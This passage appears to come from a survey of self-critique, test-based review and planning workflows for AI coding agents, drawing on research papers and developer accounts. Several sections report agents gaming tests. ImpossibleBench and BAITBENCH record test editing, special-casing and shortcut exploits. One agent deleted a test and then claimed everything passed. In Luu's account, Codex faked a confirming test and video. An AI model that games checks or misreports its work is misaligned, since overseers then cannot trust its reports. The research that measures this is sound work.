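The prompt's wording affects how readily the model finds fault, which tends to raise d and f together. The evidence on particular phrases is uneven.

- **"Check your work."** A neutral request seems to do the least damage. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers to yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The prompt that Xiang and colleagues used was also fairly neutral in one respect, since it told the reviewer to return the original program if it was correct.
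- **"Assume it is wrong."** In Zhang's test, more forceful instructions to switch answers broke more right answers than they repaired wrong ones. Yes/no questions exaggerate the harm, because changing a right answer always produces a wrong one, while a needless edit to a program often leaves it working. On real bug reports, neither the hostile self-audits nor the PAUSE message to reconsider helped much.
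- **"Explain what is wrong and fix it."** Farrag's results suggest using this when a person will read the explanation and test the fix. If software only needs a yes or no, asking for the verdict alone gives fewer false alarms and catches almost as many bugs.
- **"Show me evidence before you undo anything."** Mao and colleagues added a rule that the agent must present new evidence, which anyone could check in the workspace, before it deleted or reversed verified work. With two models in four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. The rule suits this benchmark unusually well, because no such evidence exists in any of the tasks. With a true accusation, it might stop an agent from making a necessary correction.
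- **"List the assumptions."** Neither Zhang nor Farrag tested this wording. Its advantage in principle is that it doesn't tell the model that anything is wrong, so it should cause fewer false alarms. In the rounding example, an agent might write that no other code relies on the shared function dropping fractions of a cent. Rereading the patch can't confirm that, but a search for the function's callers would lead to the invoice module and the half-cent workaround.

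## Critique backed by tests or by a second reviewer

A search for the shared function's callers can succeed where rereading fails, because it gives the model information it lacked when it wrote the patch. A critique can also improve if the reviewer hasn't seen the author's reasoning or tends to make different mistakes. Developers have five main ways to arrange this:

- Running the code shows what the program does, whatever the model believes about it. The result is only as informative as the test.
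- With a fresh context, the same model reviews the patch in a new session, without the reasoning that produced it. It has no earlier decision to defend, but it may misread the bug report in the same way again.
- A different model is less likely to share the author's blind spots. If it is also stronger, it may simply know the answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in the PAUSE experiment.
- A critic trained for the job has learned from examples which mistakes agents make and what advice gets them back on track.
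- A person may know things that appear in neither the code nor the bug report. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models wrote somewhat better tests when they had a written specification, but that people still needed to check the expected results.

A fresh context seems to help a little. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, summarizes an earlier experiment, *Cross-Context Review*, which scored reviewers by F1. This measure combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) with recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports):

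F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 24.6% for reviews in the session that produced the work and 21.7% for reviewing twice in that session. Song also cites a comparison of five methods in which model instances debate one another. Across nine benchmarks, only mixing different models helped consistently.

### Why an agent's own test can share its mistake

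Suppose the agent wrongly decides the rounding bug is in the checkout page. It adds half a cent there, writes a test that a discount of 70.5 cents appears as 71, and sees the test pass. The test would also have passed after a correct fix, so it doesn't reveal the wrong diagnosis. The agent could also misread the rounding rule. If it thinks the shop rounds every fraction up, it may write code that turns 70.1 into 71 and a test that expects 71.

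Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, express the problem as:

(p, E) ~ π(· | x)

When a coding agent checks its own patch, the same run produces the patch, the checks and their results, so one misunderstanding can shape the patch, the test and the decision to stop.

Faulty code also weakens the tests written after it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests generated after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a major reason is that models treat the buggy behaviour as intended. For example, a model that reads the shared function might write a test that requires 70.5 to become 70.

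Many of the tests that agents write check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. In tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, the files contained about 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one. The agent used the tests largely to look at the program's behaviour, so the model still had to judge whether the output was right.

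Chen and colleagues then asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved, out of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 to 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 to 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 to 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 to 291 | −32.9% |

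None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to six points for Kimi and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27, so its total didn't change. These results don't show that testing is useless, because the count covers only files whose names mark them as tests, and agents could still run the project's existing tests or short checks on the command line.

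A passing test is some evidence that a patch works. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first test that passed in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent had run the file that contained them, and 60% of the time when it had run only a script of its own.

### Running a test on the old code and the new

The simplest safeguard is to run each test on the code as it was before the patch. The useful tests are the same two kinds that SWE-bench uses for grading, called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass in *StatePortal* (2026). A fail-to-pass test shows that the repair changed something, and a pass-to-pass test guards behaviour that the repair should leave alone. In the rounding example, four tests would give these results:

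| Test | Old code | Checkout page patched | Function corrected, workaround kept | Sound fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkout page loads without an error | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A 70.5-cent discount appears as 71 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The shared function turns 70.5 into 71 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A 70.1-cent tax line on an invoice comes to 70 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

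Running the tests on the old code shows that the page-loading test is irrelevant to the bug. The discount test fails on the old code, as it should, but both bad patches still pass it. The guided search by Mohsin and colleagues has the same weakness. To reject the patch to the checkout page, the agent has to test the shared function, which it will probably do only if it already suspects that function. It can catch the broken invoices only by running a test that passed before the patch.

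A patch can also pass a fail-to-pass test without fixing the bug in general. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) deliberately creates such patches. Some apply the correct fix only to the cases in the test, and others add a special branch for the test's input. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) makes such patches harder to produce by having a separate agent write the test and tell the editing agent only whether its patch passed.

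### ExecCritic: a separate agent writes the test

Even imperfect tests can improve an agent's results, according to *REAgent* (2026). Tao and colleagues tested how good the tests have to be. Their system, ExecCritic, works as follows:

1. A test agent reads the bug report and the old code, but not the patch, and writes a test.
2. The harness runs the test on the old code. If it doesn't fail cleanly, the test agent can try again, up to five submissions in all.
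3. The harness freezes the test, so nobody can weaken it later.
4. A repair agent, which has already written a patch, receives the result. If the patch fails, the agent can revise it up to five times or submit it anyway.

In one Django task, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list escaped the check. The frozen test covered an empty list and failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

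Tao and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-35B for both roles and varied who wrote the tests. The table shows resolution rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

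The untrained model's tests lowered the score by nearly four points, even though the test agent worked separately and the harness had checked that each test failed on the old code. A test can fail on the old code because it checks for the wrong behavior, and then a correct patch will fail it too. The untrained model produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the official fix for only 22.2% of tasks. In the earlier formula for self-critique, faulty tests cause false alarms, which lead the agent to damage good work.

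Training raised the 22.2% to 62.2%. The model first imitated 5,000 recorded runs by a stronger model, which brought it to 39.6%, and then learned from rewards. A valid test earned nothing unless it failed on the old code and passed on the official fix. Beyond that, the reward depended on how well the test sorted other patches for the same bug:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

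A perfect score earned 1.0, a score of at least 0.8 earned 0.5, and anything lower earned 0.2. Tests that took the agent unusually long to write earned half as much.

The full system gained 11.4 points over the original agent, but 7.1 of them came from training the repair agent and appeared before it saw any tests. Test feedback added the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the amount of computation, but extra computation can't fully explain the 4.3 points, because the same procedure with worse tests lowered the score. The gain seems to come from new evidence, which was useful only because training had made the tests good enough.

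A strong model may not need that training. GPT-5.6 went from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests it wrote in the separate test-agent role. On SWE-bench Pro it gained only 0.7 points, although the benchmark's own tests would have added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test misses too much on Pro because a typical task there has more behaviours to check.

### Adversarial Review: a reviewer and a critic

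A second reviewer can help without running anything. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for faults, and a critic checks the review for invented or missed faults. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds while the code stays fixed. The main agent edits the code only after this exchange, and the new version gets a new review.

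They compared this with simpler arrangements on 105 LiveCodeBench puzzles, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

| Method | All puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS: three reviewers, and a fourth agent that combines their reviews | 82% | 39 |
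| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 |

In this experiment, a fresh context alone and a second opinion each made almost no difference. MARS did somewhat better and Adversarial Review did best, but both used more computation than a single review. The main agent could edit repeatedly under Adversarial Review, but only once after one or two separate reviews. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the disagreement from that of more attempts.

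On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 75.2% of tasks with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with neither. With Adversarial Review, it solved 18 more tasks than plain Claude Code and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill report one result per method, so part of the gain could be chance. The agents also had tools in this setting, so some of the gain may come from code they ran or files they opened.

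One of the successes closely resembles the rounding bug. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. Plain Claude Code and MARS both patched the code that called the reset, restoring the settings after the reset wiped them. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected, and the main agent changed the reset itself. Only this patch passed the hidden tests.

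The same process caused a failure on another task, a bug report requesting one new option in the astronomy library Astropy. Plain Claude Code added the option correctly in 24 lines. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer raised the possibility of a user calling a related function separately. The critic did not reject this concern, and the main agent made extra changes that failed the tests.

Qiu and Gill also compared the reviews with human reviewers' comments on 100 real code changes. Adversarial Review did worst, with an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case the critic found a real bug but gave way when the reviewer confidently disagreed without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They changed the prompts so that the critic had to label each objection as either based on specific code or only a concern, and the reviewer had to answer concerns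 by citing code. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested, though they had designed the change after studying failures on the same benchmark.

### RETRACE: guessing the problem from the patch

A reviewer that reads the bug report first may see in the patch whatever the report leads it to expect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, hide the report instead. Their method, RETRACE, has three stages:

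1. Working forwards, the model reconstructs the agent's argument for the repair from the bug report and the trajectory, without seeing the patch.
2. Working backwards, it reads the patch and a trajectory with the bug report removed, and describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. It compares this description with the real report, and the patch with the argument. If either pair disagrees, the agent gets a list of specific things to revise.

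All three stages use the agent's own model, and none of them runs a test. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Harness and model | Tasks | No review | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 281 | 274 | 316 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 379 | 370 | 397 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 45 | 64 | 68 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 75 | 77 | 84 |

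Li and colleagues gave Self-Refine a similar amount of computation, so the results in mini-SWE-agent are good evidence that a second viewpoint can help even when it comes from the same model. The evidence from OpenHands is weaker because, with GPT-5 mini, Self-Refine produced 19 of the 23 extra solutions, so most of the improvement came from reviewing the work a second time in any form. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once. In a test on 120 tasks, the forward stage alone and the backward stage alone each solved 68, compared with 60 without RETRACE and 73 with all three stages.

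RETRACE probably wouldn't catch the symptom-only patch to the checkout page. A model that saw only that patch would infer that the page was showing some discounts a cent too low, which is what the bug report says. The method can detect a patch that solves a different problem from the one in the report, but it can't detect that the report itself describes only a symptom.

### Training a small critic

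A critic can also give feedback while the agent is still working. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read an agent's trajectory every five or ten steps and comment on its strategy. The critic looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction in a sentence or two without writing any code. An agent that is running out of steps also gets a reminder to submit its work.

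Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critics to imitate comments by Claude Opus 4.6. They then generated comments in sets of ten and trained the smaller critic, which has 4 billion parameters, to prefer the best in each set over the worst. They did not change the agents. The table shows resolution rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
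| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

Most of the gain comes from training the critic. An untrained critic that interrupted in the same way usually helped little, and it made GPT-OSS-120B worse. Although plans from a weak model did harm in PAUSE, the trained critic was useful despite being much smaller than the agent, apparently because it had learned one narrow task.

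The trained critic helps partly by getting the agent to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 79% of runs with the critic, but in only 36% without one. The agents tested were weak, so a leading agent that rarely gets stuck would probably gain less. Gandhi and colleagues also tried intervals of five and ten steps and reported the better result for each combination, which slightly inflates the scores.

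With Claude Opus 4.6 as its critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks when the critic gave general advice and 40.6% when the critic could give details. In a sample of 50 tasks with detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30% of its patch from the critic in 23 cases, compared with one case with general advice. Much of the extra gain therefore came from the critic solving the task, and that part shouldn't count as evidence that criticism improves an agent's reasoning.

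### Do more rounds help?

A second review might find faults that the first missed. Song tested this with ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four conditions, one with a single review and three with two reviews. The results are averages per item.

| Reviews | Planted errors found | False findings | F1 |
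|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, the second with a list of questions from the first | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two, the second with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two, the second from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The second review found a few more errors, but with questions and answers it added about nine false findings for each new real one. Song argues that asking a reviewer to look again pushes it to report something even when the obvious errors are gone. A reviewer that could see the earlier conversation also tended to criticize the author's answers instead of the work. On code alone, a single review scored 0.354, while the best two-review condition scored 0.308.

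Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts a second report of the same error against the reviewer. Without duplicates, the F1 computed from the averages is about 0.41 for one review and 0.37 for two with questions and answers, so one review still scores higher. The scoring also counts real faults that Song did not plant as false alarms, which matters because Farrag found that many apparent false alarms were real faults. A team that can easily check each finding might still want the second review, since it finds more errors.

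*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on multi-round code reviews and found that most did worse as the rounds accumulated. A common error was to stop mentioning a fault that nobody had fixed.

Retries differ from repeated reviews because something outside the model can report whether each attempt succeeded. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied what makes retries work. Their programs control a simulated robot arm, so the results may not carry over to fixing bugs in a codebase. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started from 252 failed programs for lifting or stacking cubes and had up to five retries for each. The simulator reset the scene before every retry.

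| What the model received before each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| No feedback, just another attempt | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the type of failure | 85.3% |
| Advice matched to a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| The same advice for every failure on a task | 86.1% |
| Matched advice and the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

Simply trying again recovered two thirds of the failures. Advice helped, but advice for a different failure worked just as well as matched advice, so the benefit seems to have come from general guidance about the task, such as a reminder to lift an object after grasping it, rather than from diagnosing the failure. The model eventually succeeded in 92.4% of new scenes when it received such guidance before its first attempt, and in 89.6% when it received matched advice only after failures, but the difference was not significant.

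In an earlier version of the experiment, the model recovered 56.0% of failures when it wrote its own critique before each retry, fewer than when it retried without one. General guidance could also do harm. Advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5% on a task that required the arm to hold a nut by its rim.

These results show why a study of critique should compare it with plain retries. Adversarial Review, RETRACE, ExecCritic and the small critics all did better than no review, but their main comparisons don't include retries at the same cost.

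### Passing the test without fixing the bug

An agent that can see the tests may satisfy them in a way that defeats their purpose. In the rounding example, it could add a line that makes the shared function return 71 whenever the amount is exactly 70.5. Such cheating is usually hard to measure because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake.

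*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, a test might expect 3 where the task clearly implies 2. The agent's instructions put the written task first, so any program that passes must have violated it, which the paper calls cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected result, and on 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input, or created an object that compared as equal to anything.

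The wording of the prompt made a large difference on short programming puzzles:

- When the prompt told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. This was true with or without an added instruction to pass all the tests.
- When the prompt told them to examine the tests critically, stop if a test was wrong, explain the problem and not tailor the code to it, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%.

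None of the wordings significantly changed performance on the normal puzzles. Removing the words "pass all tests" was evidently not enough. The model had to be told that a test could be wrong and that stopping was acceptable.

Wording mattered much less on SWE-bench tasks. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the agent stop by submitting a phrase that called for human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

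These models date from 2025, and most real tasks can be solved honestly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents cheat in ordinary work. But prompts still don't seem to prevent cheating reliably. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and judges classified 57.1% of the solutions as exploiting a flaw in the task. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

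Restricting access to the tests is more dependable. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the normal tasks. Making them read-only preserved normal performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases to pass them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average score on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

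Sometimes an agent has a legitimate reason to edit a test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), agents assigned to repair broken tests sometimes replaced a strict check with a trivially true one. In one case the agent deleted a test it couldn't fix, then reported that everything passed. The study recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks. In the rounding example, an agent that corrects the function but leaves the workaround will see an invoice test fail, because a tax line of 70.1 cents now comes to 71. If it changes the expected amount from 70 to 71, every test will pass and customers will overpay.

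## What practitioners report

Developers who write about their own work with coding agents usually combine several techniques, so their reports can't show which one helped. But the reports cover conditions that benchmarks leave out, such as projects that run for months and users who know the product and can correct the agent halfway through.

### Tane: a plan with notes written into it

Tane (2026), in *How I Use Claude Code*, describes about nine months of using Claude Code as a main development tool. The examples come from web applications and include database migrations, API endpoints and settings pages. Tane never lets the agent write code before approving a written plan. The workflow has five steps:

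1. Research. The agent reads the relevant part of the codebase and writes its findings to a file, `research.md`. Tane reads the file to check that the agent has understood the system.
2. Plan. The agent writes `plan.md`, which covers the approach, the files it will change, the trade-offs and snippets of the new code.
3. Annotate. Tane opens the plan in a text editor, writes corrections into it, and tells the agent to address them but not to implement anything yet. This happens between one and six times.
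4. List the tasks. The agent adds a detailed checklist to the plan.
5. Implement. A stock prompt tells the agent to do everything on the list, tick off each item, run the type checker continuously and not stop until it has finished.

Tane considers the third step the most valuable. Some notes are only two words long, such as "not optional" beside a parameter the agent had marked as optional. According to one note, the planned retry code is redundant because another part of the system already retries failed jobs. Others are instructions to cut features or leave certain functions unchanged. Many of the notes contain decisions the agent could not have found in the code, so the plan also lets a person supply outside evidence.

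Tane claims that the workflow prevents wasted effort and gives much better results for few tokens, but offers no figures. Without a plan, the agent tends to make a reasonable but wrong assumption and build on it for 15 minutes. Even with an approved plan, Tane still has to correct mistakes, such as a function the agent never wrote or a settings page it put in the wrong application. If a whole approach goes wrong, Tane discards the changes and asks for something smaller.

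In *Getting Good Results from Claude Code*, Dzombak (2025) uses a similar approach for about a dozen small programs, including one that turns a Flickr photo stream into an RSS feed. Dzombak writes a specification first, then uses a standing instruction file to tell the agent to split complex work into three to five stages, each with a goal and specific tests. After three failed attempts at one problem, the agent must stop, record what failed, look at two or three similar implementations and consider whether a simpler approach exists.

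The main benefit for Dzombak is that most of these programs now exist, since they would otherwise have taken too long to be worth writing. Dzombak has found it "surprisingly fruitful" to ask the agent to review its own code, but still finds that AI-written code is often incorrect or inefficient, and reads all of it in professional work.

### The objections on Hacker News

In February 2026 a user called vinhnx posted Tane's account to the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 352 comments within 12 hours. Some commenters had arrived at the same workflow independently. One defended it on the grounds that a written plan exposes the model's assumptions before they harden into code. Others raised objections:

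- The workflow is not new. It closely resembles plan mode and existing specification tools, and Tane may not notice when the built-in version overtakes the homemade one.
- The agent implements everything in one go, which can leave thousands of lines that nobody understands. Several commenters preferred to plan in phases and review each one.
- Tane mentions a type checker and manual testing but no automated tests.
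- The corrections go into a plan for one task, so the agent may repeat the same mistakes on the next.
- Nobody can plan everything in advance. One commenter had built a live ticketing system for a club by starting with a thin version that worked from end to end, then adding one piece at a time with tests at the risky points.

The longest argument was about wording. Tane says the agent skims the code unless the prompt includes words such as "deeply" and "in great details". Some commenters called this superstition and asked for statistics, while others suggested that such words make the agent open more files and reason for longer. A developer could test this by counting the files the agent opens with and without those words in the prompt.

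One supporter did give numbers, and said that the failure rate of their automated video-making process fell from perhaps 40% to under 10% after the model began to plan first and then execute each step. But the new version also checked the result of each step before starting the next, and the earlier arithmetic on splitting tasks shows that such checks alone could produce most of such a gain.

### One feature, with and without Spec Kit

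Most accounts describe only the workflow that the author prefers, but Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) compares two. The author deleted a feature for managing circuits, about 1,000 lines of code, from a hobby application they had written for recording go-kart races. They then rebuilt the feature with GitHub's Spec Kit, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared this with their usual method, which is to request a small change, test it at once, and read the code while the agent works on the next change.

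| | Spec Kit | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Author's time reviewing and testing | about 5.5 hours | 24 minutes |
| Lines of code | about 990 | about 1,000 |
| Lines of planning documents | 4,839 | 0 |

These figures cover both stages of the Spec Kit work, which took about 12 times as long in total. The author spent two hours reading plan files and later thought this might have been unnecessary. Without those two hours, Spec Kit still took about eight times as long.

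The extra documents didn't prevent an obvious bug. In the first Spec Kit version, the form for a new racing session never loaded the list of circuits. The specification was correct, so revising it would not have helped, and the author pasted the error message into the chat instead. Much of the planning material was padding. One file describing a small module was four times as long as the module, and another gave the possibility that users might be wearing gloves as a reason for a design.

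The comparison is unusually concrete, but it involves one developer and one feature. It also gave specifications less chance to help than a new project would, because the author had already built the feature and knew what it should do. A specification is most useful when it exposes a decision that nobody has made. Even so, the specification showed that old session records would need converting to the new format, which the author found insightful.

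The author calls Spec Kit a return to waterfall development, the older practice of completing a design before writing any code. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) calls that a common misconception about specification-first work. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has written for the blog of Kiro, Amazon's specification tool. The go-kart comparison doesn't settle the disagreement, since a one-page specification would avoid most of the overhead the author measured.

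### Steinberger: replacing plan files with a conversation

Steinberger also used to write big specifications and let an agent work from them for hours, but gave this up a few months later (*Just Talk To It*, Steinberger, 2025). Steinberger works alone on a web application of about 300,000 lines, with a browser extension and other programs attached, and runs three to eight Codex agents in parallel.

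For a new feature, Steinberger pastes in some ideas, asks the agent to read code, and discusses the design until it seems ready. A phrase such as "let's discuss" or "give me options" is enough to make Codex wait for approval. Steinberger estimates how many files a change should touch, and if an agent takes longer than expected, interrupts it, asks for its status, and redirects or stops it. For visual work, Steinberger starts with a deliberately vague request and develops the design as the page changes on screen.

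Steinberger still plans tricky features by asking for a written specification and having a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, review it, which "surprisingly often" improves the plan a great deal. Steinberger argues against plan mode because Codex already does some of the deliberation on its own, reading many files before it edits, whereas Claude needed a special mode to slow it down.

The claimed benefit is speed, but Steinberger also reports drawbacks. He spends about a fifth of his working time on refactoring, which he also has agents do. Occasionally, Codex refactors for half an hour and then reverts everything.

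Another reason to doubt long planning is that, as ezyang (2026) argues, writing, testing and deploying code teach a developer things that are hard to work out by thinking alone. Exploring designs in conversation can also waste time. Willison (2026) quotes Lalit Maganti, the developer of syntaqlite, who spent weeks with AI exploring designs that felt productive but "collapsed under scrutiny". Maganti points out that a developer can check code by compiling it and running its tests, but has no such check for a design. That may be why comparing options is less reliable for architecture than for a bug with a known symptom.

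Developers can also make the most important design decision themselves and delegate the rest. *Strategies and Tactics for working with Coding Agents* (2025) describes six months spent building a chemistry tutor, with Claude writing about 98% of the code. The developer wrote the other 2%, mostly the data model, which defines what objects the program contains, who owns them and how they relate. The data model usually took only 10 to 50 lines at a time, but the rest of the program depended on it.

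Claude made inconsistent choices where the developer set no pattern. Pages had slightly different shades of blue, and their widths varied between 960, 1,000, 1,024 and 1,200 pixels. Claude also spread unnecessary features. After the developer imported a teachers' manual full of bureaucratic labels, Claude worked those labels into the practice problems. Handwritten lesson plans of about 50 words worked much better. Adding material to a plan can therefore make the result worse if nobody removes what is irrelevant.

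### Reehals: a second model that must produce a failing test

In *No, the sun does not shine out of Claude's backside*, Reehals (2026) describes putting more of the effort in after the first draft. Reehals builds libraries and utilities with Claude Opus 4.5 and uses Codex 5.2 only as a reviewer. When Codex reports a fault, Reehals asks it for a test that fails because of the fault, reads the report, and copies it to Claude by hand. Reehals could automate the copying but doesn't, because the delay forces a person to read each problem.

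Reehals considers these exchanges among the best lessons of working with agents. Other safeguards, including linters, compiler checks and tests, stopped code from breaking immediately but did not ensure a good design. Claude still sometimes builds something too elaborate, and Reehals has to interrupt it.

Codex has never accepted Claude's first attempt, and approval often takes many rounds. Every first attempt may have been faulty, or a reviewer may always find something to report. Requiring a failing test removes complaints that nobody can demonstrate, but Reehals still has to read the tests to catch any that expect the wrong result.

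### Luu: heavy testing and little review

Dan Luu relies much less on reading code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) traces this preference to a decade at the chip designer Centaur. The company did not review code by default. It used about 1,000 machines to generate and run tests around the clock, and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu argues that agents can now write more code than any team can read, so testing has to replace review.

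The main technique is fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checking that certain rules always hold. For the rounding bug, a rule might be that no rounded amount differs from the exact amount by more than half a cent. Testing random amounts would soon show that the shared function turns 70.9 into 70. Applying the same rule to the invoices as well would catch the careless fix, which turns an invoice line of 70.1 into 71, even if the developer didn't know about the workaround.

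Luu finds that fuzzing turns up more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false positives. But without guidance, agents write poor fuzzers that miss basic cases, so a person has to tell them how to vary the inputs. Luu also uses agents to turn customer support tickets into proposed fixes. A person at Luu's company still reviews these fixes, and Luu knows of no false positives so far.

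Luu has good reason to distrust an agent's account of its own checks. In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find the change that introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, said that a test confirmed it, and supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the whole demonstration was fake. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected result.

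According to Luu, agents asked to explain when a bug appeared are completely wrong about half the time, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Making them run code to test the explanation removes most of these errors. This works better than having agents check each other's reasoning, though doing both works better still. These are impressions from practice, but they agree with the controlled tests in which running the code helped more than further reasoning.

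Luu has also seen agents explore badly. While building a program to play the board game Azul, Luu found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggested only approaches that could not work. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable later failed in the same ways, though Fable could work effectively on its own after 15 to 20 corrections. When Luu chose the measurements and the direction, the earlier models still produced a superhuman program in about five hours of Luu's time.

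### Prompts that tell the agent to wait or look further

Other developers add a sentence or two to an ordinary request. In *Question the Requirements*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter tells Claude Code in most requests to ask clarifying questions before starting. Another keeps a standing instruction to search for solutions beyond those the user has suggested, but suspects it could be worded better.

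*How I'm using coding agents in September 2025* (2025) includes a longer prompt for the same purpose. The agent first looks at the current state of the project, then asks questions one at a time, preferably multiple choice, until the idea has become a design. Looking at the project first should improve the questions, as it did for the Claude models in the *Ambig-SWE* experiment.

Luu tests reasoning by asking independent agents to review a problem, some in the style of well-known engineers and four as "contrarians". One persona tends to resist needless complexity, and another insists on measuring before building. Luu found that adding contrarians improved results for the same time or token budget, but the agents still needed a person to guide them.

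### A complete workflow for the rounding bug

In this invented session, a developer uses Tane's steps on the rounding bug and adds a reviewer like Reehals's at the end. The developer doesn't know about the half-cent workaround when the session starts.

1. Research. The developer writes: "Find everything that calls the shared rounding function. Record what each caller passes to it in research.md. Don't change any code." The file lists the checkout page and the invoice module, and mentions that the invoice module "adjusts" its amounts first. The developer asks what that means and learns about the half cent.
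2. Plan. "Write plan.md. Give two explanations that put the fault in different files, and run something that rules one out." The agent calls the function directly with 70.5 and gets 70, so the fault is not in the checkout page. It proposes to correct the function now, remove the half cent in a later clean-up, and recalculate past orders.
3. Annotate. Beside the clean-up, the developer writes "same step, or invoices come out high". Beside the list of tests goes "add a 70.1-cent tax line, must stay 70", and beside the past orders, "remove, finance will decide". The next prompt is: "Address my notes and update the plan. Don't implement yet."
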